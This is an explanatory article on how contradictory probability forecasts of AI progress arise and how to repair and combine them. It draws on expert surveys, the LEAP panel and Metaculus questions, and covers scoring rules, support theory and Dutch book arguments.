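# Combining Incoherent Forecasts of AI Progress into Usable Probabilities

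## What coherent forecasts are and why AI forecasts need combining

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are mostly stated as probabilities, such as a 50% chance that machines reach some milestone by a given year, or a 5% chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. They come from AI researchers, professional forecasters, users of forecasting websites and, more recently, language models. A set of probabilities is coherent if one probability distribution could produce all of them, and incoherent otherwise. Forecasts of AI are often incoherent, and even forecasters who never contradict themselves can give probabilities that differ severalfold. Statisticians and psychologists have developed methods for repairing the contradictions and combining the differing numbers into one.

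*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a contradiction in the answers to a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Some gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Others gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10% and their mean was 19.4%. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause this outcome, and Katja Grace, who leads the survey, treats it as a more specific version of the same problem in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, but it received a higher median and a higher mean.

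No single researcher made this mistake, because each saw only one version of the question, chosen at random. Chance is also a poor explanation, since the groups had 1,321 and 661 people and their means differ by about 2.7 standard errors. The 2022 survey also produced the same ordering, with medians of 5% and 10%. The survey therefore gives two probabilities of extinction from AI that cannot both be right.

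### Odds, and the rules a set of forecasts must obey

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 80% means odds of 4 (four to one), 50% means odds of 1, and 20% means odds of 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability back. Odds make differences near zero easier to see, which is useful because many forecasts of AI catastrophe are near zero. Going from 50% to 51% moves the odds from 1 to 1.04, while going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles them. Several combining methods use the logarithm of the odds, which is 0 at 50%, about 1.39 at 80% and about −1.39 at 20%.

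The rules come from treating each way the future could go as a possible world. Only one of these worlds will turn out to be real. Each world gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of an event is the total weight of the worlds in which it happens. A set of forecasts is coherent if at least one assignment of weights produces all of them.

If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. This rule is called additivity, and it means that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%. Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) is a group of yes-or-no questions on a public forecasting website, one for each year in which an AI might win a large mathematics prize. In July 2025, the users' probabilities were 17% for 2025,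 32% for 2026, 23.8% for 2027 and 35.8% for 2028 or later, which add up to 108.6%. Someone who bought a bet with a $1 payout on each option at those prices would pay about $1.09 and get back at most $1.

Taking medians can also break additivity, even when every forecaster respects it. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,704 researchers split 100% over five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The mean answers (23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%) add up to 100%, but the medians (10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%) add up to 75%. When each person's answers add up to 100%, the means always do too, but the medians may not. Suppose three people each put 80% on a different one of three outcomes and 10% on each of the other two. All three forecasts are coherent, but the median for each outcome is 10%, so the medians add up to 30%.

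An event also cannot be more likely than one it implies. The extinction answers break this rule, but those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) are consistent with it. The institute regularly polls LEAP, a panel of AI experts and proven forecasters. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median expert gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, and a 15% chance of one that size from any cause.

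Deadlines are a special case of the same rule. Anything that happens by 2035 has also happened by 2040, so the probability for 2040 can't be lower than the probability for 2035. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster because of his high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates when AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. He gave 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. Subtracting gives 38% for 2028 to 2030, 40% for 2031 to 2040, and 20% for later or never. If he had given a later deadline a lower probability than an earlier one, the period between them would have a negative probability.

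The last rule concerns conditional probability, the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \text{ given } A)$$

The median LEAP expert gave a 62% probability that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. Assuming such an event happens, the experts gave even odds that it would come by 2035. Together these answers imply a probability of about 0.62 × 0.5 = 31% that it happens by 2035, though this is only an approximation because it treats two medians as one person's answers. An expert who gave both answers but, when asked directly, put the probability by 2035 at 45% would be incoherent.

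The same rule applies to a forecast and its scenarios. If the scenarios cover every possibility, the overall probability is the average of the probabilities under each one, weighted by how likely each scenario is, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest. The median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance under slow progress and a 10% chance under rapid progress. The overall figure was 5%, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

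### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts can be coherent, meaning consistent with one another, without being accurate. The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, $(p - o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

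*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, which he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a group of independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs. The 5% forecast therefore scores badly, with a Brier score of $(0.05 - 1)^2 = 0.9025$ and a log score of $\ln 0.05 = -3.00$.

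| Probability given | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event happens | Log, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.01 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | −3.00 | −0.05 |
| 20% | 0.6400 | 0.0400 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The two scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% gets nearly the same Brier score as a forecast of 5%, but its log score is 1.6 points lower, and a forecast of 0% gets a log score of minus infinity. Pushing small probabilities of AI events closer to zero is therefore much riskier under the log score.

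The Brier and log scores are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting her real probability. If she believes $p$ and reports $q$, her expected Brier score is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$. Its slope in $q$ is $2(q-p)$, so it is lowest at $q = p$. A similar calculation works for the log score. Under such rules, for any incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set that scores better however events turn out.

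### Calibration, and why coherence is not enough

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. One event can't show whether she is calibrated, because if she gives 5% to many unrelated events, about one in twenty should happen, and the Riemann proof could have been one of those. Checking calibration takes many resolved questions, and no questions about AI in 2050 have resolved yet.

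Checking forecasts for coherence is easy because it requires no outcomes, but for the same reason it is a weak test of their accuracy. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. That date breaks no rule of probability, but it was 28 years too late. Todd's own forecasts on the LEAP panel for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, were also consistent with each other. He forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

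Coherence also doesn't show which of two conflicting sets of forecasts is more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute now publishes risk forecasts from four language models and takes their median. In September 2026 the median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause, it was 1.1%, 8.5% and 19%. These forecasts satisfy every rule above, and so do those of the human experts, who gave a 2% probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 and 4.2% for any catastrophe. Yet the models' median for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 is three times the experts' figure, and the individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

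### Who makes AI forecasts, and in what form

Surveys of AI researchers reach the most people. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to every author they could find from six publication venues, and 15% took part. These people know the technology but, as Grace and colleagues point out, have no special skill at forecasting. Most questions also went to only a random subset of the sample.

Expert panels such as LEAP are smaller and question the same people repeatedly. LEAP includes more than 330 AI scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators gave that name to the most accurate 2% of forecasters in a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Superforecasters' track record comes largely from geopolitical questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk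 Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts by 169 superforecasters and subject experts in a 2022 tournament on long-term risks. It found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Anyone can forecast on question platforms such as Metaculus, but a question can attract very few people. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), another question about the Millennium Prize Problems, had a median forecast of December 2035 from 17 people.

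Language models are the newest source of forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that one matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that, according to Epoch AI, takes its questions from prediction markets and public databases. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Alexander's conversations with researchers at the institute suggest that models still do worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, and he adds that both human and machine forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

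These sources put their answers in three main forms. Mayland gave a probability for a date, 40% by 2030. The 17 Metaculus forecasters gave dates for set probabilities, with a quarter of their combined distribution falling before 2030, half before December 2035 and three quarters before August 2045. Both forms describe points on one curve, the probability that the milestone has arrived by each year.

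A date can depend on a hidden condition, however. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 as the year by which most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (roughly, a commercial system that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work) exists. But that year assumes the panel will agree before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%. If we draw a straight line between the experts' conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057.

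The remaining form of forecast divides 100% among scenarios. LEAP's experts gave an average of 35% to AI being a "technology of the century" by 2040, on a par with electricity, 24% to the next level up and 11% to the highest, leaving 30% for the lower levels. These percentages are easy to misread because each may be a forecaster's probability for a scenario or her guess at the share of judges who will later pick it. A person certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the judges to call it rapid. *Introducing LEAP* summarised one question as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, and a reader objected that this misreported the answers.

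### What makes a combined probability usable

Someone who must plan around AI cannot act on 2%, 6% and 1.5% at once, so they need at least a single probability for each event. The obvious way to get one is to average the forecasts. Grace and colleagues note that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of them are poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Shared errors do not cancel, and Todd presents evidence that most AI forecasters erred in the same direction.

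The numbers for related events must also be consistent, or the planner will get a different answer depending on which one she starts from. They should be calibrated as far as anyone can check. For distant milestones, that means checking the same forecasters, or the same method, on questions that resolve sooner.

The wording of a question should not change the forecast unless it changes the event. In the 2023 survey, the forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. The LEAP and Metaculus questions, however, describe different events. Mayland put only 2% on the 2027 deadline largely because LEAP's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute does, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Under that rule, the Riemann proof of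 November 2026 cannot count before late 2028. The Metaculus question has no such wait, but it requires an AI working independently and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Anyone averaging the two forecasts first has to adjust them to a common event.

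## How forecasts of AI milestones come to contradict one another

The 2047 and 2116 dates come from the same survey. Contradictions like this one can come from the wording of a question, the format of the answer, the way a question divides up the future, random error, or misreading. The remedy depends on the cause. Averaging removes some contradictions and adjusting the numbers to make them consistent removes others, but a few require asking the question again.

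### Tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues asked two randomly chosen groups different versions of a question about when machines would outperform people at everything. One group, of 1,714 people, forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other, of 774, forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), which exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both versions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

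An occupation is either one complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. FAOL should therefore be at least as probable as HLMI by any given year. But the combined forecasts give HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance only by 2037. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the survey data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that the combined FAOL curve reaches 20% only in 2051, four years after the HLMI curve reaches 50%.

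These curves depend partly on how analysts fit them to each person's answers, but the gap also appears in the raw answers. Among researchers who gave dates, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. Among those who gave probabilities for 20 years ahead, the medians were 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

The gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor was 75 years in 2016 (2061 against 2136), 104 years in 2022 (2060 against 2164) and 69 years in 2023. Chance cannot explain a gap that recurs in the same direction. It persisted even though both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Earlier dates for both events would therefore not make the forecasts consistent, which matters for reading the 2024 survey, summed up in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner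 than we thought".

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that people answered the same question differently when it was worded differently. The paper also lists differences between the two sets of questions that might contribute to the gap.

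One is that only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". A researcher who expects a war or a collapse could then coherently give FAOL a later date, because

$$P(\text{FAOL}) \ge P(\text{no disruption}) \times P(\text{HLMI given no disruption})$$

If disruption alone explained the gap, researchers would have to consider a major disruption of science at least 80% likely within 40 years. Their raw median forecasts gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years and FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years, so the probability of no disruption could be at most 10% / 50% = 20%. This calculation treats the medians of two groups as one person's beliefs, but 80% is so high that disruption probably accounts for only part of the gap.

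Before answering, the FAOL group also had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would become automatable, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last. Someone who has just given a date for the job she thinks hardest to automate will not give an earlier date for all jobs. These questions may have biased the group's answers, or improved them by reminding respondents of obstacles that the HLMI group overlooked.

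In their preprint, Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may have counted physical work as part of occupations but not of tasks. The jobs that the FAOL group named as the last to be automated are some evidence against this. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77.

The preprint also suggests that people read FAOL as requiring companies to adopt the machines, despite the instruction. At least one later paper, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes the FAOL estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment".

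If people did read the questions differently, they may have been forecasting two different events, in which case their forecasts don't contradict each other. Someone might take a task to be a short, well-specified piece of work, and an occupation to include vague responsibilities that no list of tasks captures. Connacher Murphy, one of the people behind the LEAP panel, thinks people can reasonably dispute that tasks and occupations are equivalent. He wrote this in reply to Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), which attributes the gap to wording.

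In Adamczewski's histograms, the FAOL probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form one cluster near 0 and another near 1, while the HLMI answers never split so sharply. We would expect this pattern if respondents interpreted the FAOL question in two different ways, but real disagreement would look the same.

Adamczewski merges the HLMI and FAOL forecasts into one with a median of 2073, partly because far more people have reported the HLMI date than the FAOL date. Merging makes sense if the wording pushed people in both directions around one belief, but if HLMI and FAOL are different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either. Researchers could find out which is true by asking the same people both questions, showing them any conflict, and asking which answer they would change.

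### Dates and probabilities

Within each of these groups, Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the answer. Half of the researchers received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave the number of years until each. The other half received numbers of years and gave the probability that the milestone would be feasible by then. The raw medians, as Adamczewski reports them, were:

| Milestone | Researchers who gave dates | Researchers who gave probabilities |
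|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

The two formats give different forecasts for HLMI at every level. One gives a 50% chance within 20 years, while the other gives a 30% chance within 20 years and reaches 50% after 40 years. After curve fitting, the times to a 50% chance are 17 and 34 years. The FAOL forecasts are closer where the formats overlap, with a 10% chance after 40 years in one format and after 50 years in the other.

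The same contradiction appears in forecasts for individual occupations. Researchers who estimated the probability that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median of 50%. Among those who instead named the year when the probability would reach 50%, about 85% chose a year before 2043.

As with the extinction questions, the contradiction appears only when the researchers' answers are compared with one another, because each researcher used one format throughout the survey. Checking each person's answers separately might find nothing to repair. Since the researchers were assigned to formats at random, the two halves should have had the same beliefs on average, so many people must have given answers they would not have given in the other format.

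In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues found that people who gave probabilities for set years implied later dates for AI milestones than people who gave years for set probabilities. They do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight both equally. AI Impacts has kept every version of the questions in later surveys for the same reason. Averaging keeps the choice of format from deciding the result, but the average is accurate only if the two formats' errors cancel.

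Format can matter far more when probabilities are tiny. Bouchard describes a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute on human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Murphy objected that this is a problem of measuring low probabilities and is little evidence about question wording in general. The objection is fair for most AI milestones, but forecasts of AI catastrophe are low probabilities too.

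### Dividing an event into parts

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description calls to mind a certain amount of evidence, its support $s$. The probability that $A$ and not $B$ is true is then

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

Breaking a description into parts brings more possibilities to mind, so people usually give the parts a higher total probability than the whole. Tversky and Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a given cause. On average, the students gave 58% to natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately and gave 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. The effect was larger for cancer, which students put at 32% as a whole, while their estimates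 for seven types of cancer added up to 70%.

The formula can give AI scenarios probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Suppose slow, moderate and rapid progress each have a support of 2. A forecaster who judges one scenario at a time compares it with "anything else", which should have a support of 4 but gets only 3 because she does not spell out the two scenarios it contains. Each scenario then receives 2 / (2 + 3) = 40%, and the three add up to 120%. The forecasts for the four Metaculus questions on the Olympiad prize also added up to more than 100%, at 108.6%.

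Support theory also fits the survey's extinction answers, where the narrower question received the higher probability. Naming loss of control gives respondents a concrete way for the catastrophe to happen, which they have to think of themselves when asked about AI advances in general. The FAOL questions may have worked in the opposite direction, since thinking of the last job to be automated makes it seem more likely that full automation will not have happened by a given date.

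When a forecaster must divide exactly 100% among listed options, the total can no longer give the problem away. The list itself still affects the answers, however. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen called this partition dependence in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start by giving every option the same share and then adjust too little towards what they believe. With $n$ options, a belief $b$ and a weight $\lambda$ on the equal split, the answer is roughly

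$$p = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} + (1 - \lambda)\, b$$

If a forecaster believes that rapid progress has a 10% chance, but her answers put a weight of $\lambda = 0.3$ on an even split among the listed scenarios, she will give it 17% on a list of three scenarios and 12% on a list of six. The probabilities on each list add up to 100%, so neither answer looks wrong on its own. Across five studies, Fox and Clemen found that the way the possibilities were divided affected probabilities for both separate events and ranges of a quantity. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

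### Random error

Some incoherence may need no psychology of descriptions at all. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts argue in *Surprisingly Rational* (2014) that people follow the rules of probability but make random errors along the way. In their model, a person estimates a probability by recalling examples and counting those in which the event happened. She misreads each example with a probability $d$ of less than one half. If the true proportion is $p$, her average estimate is

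$$p(1-d) + (1-p)d = (1-2d)\,p + d$$

This pulls every estimate towards 50%. With $d$ at 10%, an event with a probability of 2% gets an average estimate of 11.6%. For $n$ mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility, the estimates add up on average to

$$1 + (n-2)\,d$$

The probabilities for two outcomes therefore add up to 100%, as support theory also predicts, while those for four add up to 120% if the error rate $d$ is 10%. An error rate of 4.3% would produce the Olympiad total of 108.6%.

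The model also predicts that people's estimates will, on average, satisfy one rule of probability: $P(A) + P(B) = P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ or } B)$. In the model, each of the four estimates carries the same extra $d$, so the errors cancel. In two experiments, Costello and Watts found that people's judgments came very close to this equality, even though the same people often broke other rules.

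Random error explains well why totals are a little too high and why a forecaster, whether a person or a language model, gives different numbers on different days, but it does not explain well the gaps in the AI Impacts survey. In the model, a more probable event always has a higher average estimate, so when many people answer, error at a single rate cannot make the average for a narrower event higher than the average for a broader one. Nor can it turn one belief into a median of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL, because it would move both answers in the same way.

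Averaging many forecasts reduces the scatter from random error but leaves the pull towards 50%, which every forecaster shares.

### The LEAP scenarios

Readers sometimes misunderstand which question forecasters answered. LEAP's figures were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which left 49% for moderate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these as probabilities, but the experts had predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for actual progress. This is a metaprediction, a forecast of what other forecasters will say.

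Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes does not give a probability. An expert who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario answers 30%, and so does one who is 99% sure. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean he has a 55% chance of winning.

A small calculation shows the size of the possible error. Suppose 70% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario if progress really is rapid, and 15% will choose it anyway if progress is not. An expert who gives rapid progress a probability $p$ should then expect a share of

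$$0.70\,p + 0.15\,(1-p)$$

If the forecaster thinks rapid progress is only 5% likely, she should answer about 18%. An answer of 23% implies a probability of about 15%. The expected share of the panel choosing the rapid scenario equals that scenario's probability $p$ for every value of $p$ only if the whole panel will agree on the right scenario.

Murphy defended the method, arguing that nobody can objectively measure whether progress was "rapid", but anyone can count the panel's votes in 2030, so the institute can reward accurate answers. He also cited earlier research on questions settled by a group's later judgment. He would have kept the word "probability" but specified that it meant the probability that reality best matches a scenario. By December 2, 2025, however, the institute had changed both the report and its announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to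 choose the rapid scenario.

Bouchard had also criticised the list of scenarios because it has no option for little or no progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, and some household robots can make coffee. Murphy replied that "best matching" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, that the panel is sophisticated enough to understand this, and that some members thought the slow scenario had already arrived. He also said longer lists make surveys more tiring and the answers worse.

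Leading experts have been found to show partition dependence, which weakens the argument that relies on the panel's sophistication. Bouchard adds that testing how much the list of outcomes affects the answers takes at least two versions of a question. Murphy says that LEAP includes such tests.

When experts misunderstand a question, or readers misunderstand the answers, the error may not be visible in the numbers. The LEAP shares add up to 100%, and averaging more of them would only give a more precise estimate of the panel's vote. The table compares this cause with the others.

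| Cause | Sign in the data | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Similar groups give different answers to what seems to be one event, survey after survey | Re-asking, with both wordings put to the same people. Averaging gives a compromise, and a meaningless one if the events differ |
| Answer format | Dates and probabilities from similar groups imply different curves | Averaging the formats limits the effect. Re-asking the same people in both formats can show which answer they stand by |
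| Judging the parts of an event separately | The parts add up to more than the whole | Repair corrects the total but does not show which part was too high. Averaging does not help |
| A fixed list of options | The total is 100%, but the shares change with the list | Re-asking with a different list |
| Random error | Answers vary from one occasion to the next, and totals for three or more outcomes are slightly too high | Averaging reduces the variation, and repair corrects the total |
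| A misread question | Often none | Re-asking, or describing the answers correctly |

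## Moving contradictory forecasts to the nearest coherent set

Suppose a forecaster gives slow AI progress by 2030 a 90% chance, moderate progress 25% and rapid progress 5%, when exactly one of the three must happen. Her probabilities add up to 120%, so at least one is too high. Coherentization replaces them with the nearest set that adds up to 100%, without asking her for new answers or knowing the outcome. The result depends on the definition of "nearest". Under three common definitions, the probability of rapid progress becomes 0%, 2.7% or 4.2%.

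### What incoherence costs

The oldest argument against incoherence is about betting. If a forecaster gives an event a 25% chance, she should consider 25 cents a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if it happens. The forecaster above would pay 90, 25 and 5 cents for tickets on her three scenarios. She would spend $1.20, exactly one ticket would pay out a dollar, and she would lose 20 cents whatever happened. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If her probabilities had added up to 80%, a bookmaker could have bought the three tickets from her for 80 cents and collected a dollar.

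The argument also applies when one event implies another. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the raw median answers were a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and a 10% chance of FAOL within 50 years. If machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, HLMI within 40 years implies FAOL within 50. Someone who adopted both medians would buy a ticket that pays $1 if HLMI happens within 40 years for 50 cents, and sell a ticket that pays $1 if FAOL happens within 50 years for 10 cents. If both events happen, the payouts cancel, and if neither happens, there are no payouts, so she loses 40 cents either way. If only FAOL happens, she loses $1.40.

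The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. If someone's probabilities break the rules, it is possible to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss for someone whose probabilities are coherent. Nau proves a general version of the theorem in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability* and discusses how to find incoherence by linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints. The program looks for weights on the possible worlds that reproduce every forecast. If no such weights exist, some set of bets guarantees a loss, and those bets point to the forecasts that conflict.

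The Dutch book argument has several weaknesses as a reason to repair forecasts. A forecaster can refuse to bet, or never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit her. The philosopher Alan Hájek points out that the same incoherent prices also allow bets that guarantee her a gain, because anyone who takes the other side of a Dutch book is certain to win. For AI forecasts the losses are especially remote, since a bet on the year 2100 would pay out long after most of the forecasters had died.

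Another objection is that forecasters may not know about every logical link between their forecasts. Some versions of the rules give every necessary truth a probability of 100%, which makes someone who is 90% sure of a true mathematical conjecture incoherent, even though 90% may be a sensible reading of the evidence. Similarly, a researcher who doubts that tasks add up to occupations has a reason for her answers, even if the link turns out to hold.

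### Why some coherent forecast always scores better

Another argument uses a scoring rule instead of a bookmaker. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better total score however events turn out. No alternative beats a coherent set in every outcome. The result holds for every continuous proper scoring rule, extending Bruno de Finetti's earlier proof for the Brier score.

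Suppose one event implies another. A forecaster who gives the first 95% and the second 55% gets a total Brier score of 0.205 if both happen, 1.105 if only the second happens, and 1.205 if neither does. Someone who gives them 60% and 90% gets 0.17, 0.37 and 1.17, which is lower, and so better, in all three cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the principle that makes this an argument for coherence: nobody should choose an option when another is better in every possible state of the world.

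The theorem is easiest to understand geometrically. If each event has its own axis, a set of forecasts is a point. Each possible world is also a point, with a 1 for every event that happens in it and a 0 for every event that does not. A coherent set of forecasts is a weighted average of the possible worlds' points. The coherent forecasts therefore form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

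For slow, moderate and rapid progress, the worlds are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the coherent forecasts fill the flat triangle between them. The forecaster's point (0.90, 0.25, 0.05) lies outside it. For HLMI and FAOL, the worlds are "neither", "FAOL only" and "both". The assumed link rules out "HLMI only", so the coherent forecasts fill half of a square. The distance from a point to the coherent region measures how incoherent the forecasts are. Coherentization projects the point onto the region, moving it to the nearest coherent point.

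The proof is short for the Brier score. Let $p$ be the original forecasts, $q$ the nearest coherent ones and $o$ the world that turns out to be real. The total Brier score of $p$ is its squared distance from $o$, and

$$\|p-o\|^2 = \|p-q\|^2 + \|q-o\|^2 + 2\,(p-q)\cdot(q-o)$$

Because the region is convex and $q$ is its nearest point to $p$, the angle at $q$ between the directions to $p$ and to $o$ is at least 90 degrees. The last term is therefore never negative, and

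$$\|q-o\|^2 \le \|p-o\|^2 - \|p-q\|^2$$

Moving contradictory forecasts to the nearest coherent set improves their total Brier score by at least the squared distance they move. The same argument works for other proper scores, with a different measure of distance called a Bregman divergence.

The inequality also shows that a small repair can gain only a little. The four Metaculus forecasts for the Olympiad prize added up to 108.6%, so the nearest coherent set takes 2.15 percentage points off each. Whichever year turns out to be right, this improves the total Brier score by 4 × 0.0215² ≈ 0.002, while the score itself cannot be below 0.6.

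The theorem only compares the repaired forecasts with the original ones, so the repaired forecasts may still be poorly calibrated or inaccurate. Nor does it imply that coherent forecasts are better in general. If progress is slow, a coherent forecaster who gave rapid progress 90% will score far worse than the incoherent one above. The guarantee also applies to the total score, not to the score on each question. The repair lowers the probability of moderate progress from 25% to 17.5%, so that forecast will score worse if progress turns out to be moderate.

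### Three ways to measure distance

Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, justifies moving to the nearest coherent set by a principle of "minimal mutilation": when probabilities are flawed, change them as little as possible. Several measures of change are available, however. With $p_i$ for the original probabilities and $q_i$ for the repaired ones, the three discussed here are

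$$\text{squared distance: } \sum_i (q_i - p_i)^2$$

$$\text{generalized Kullback-Leibler: } \sum_i \left( q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} - q_i + p_i \right)$$

$$\text{log-odds version: } \sum_i \Big[\, q_i\,(\ln q_i - \ln p_i) + (1-q_i)\big(\ln(1-q_i) - \ln(1-p_i)\big) \Big]$$

When the outcomes are exclusive and exhaustive, each distance measure gives a simple rule. Minimizing squared distance shifts every probability by the same number of percentage points. Minimizing the generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence multiplies every probability by the same factor, and the log-odds version multiplies all the odds by the same factor.

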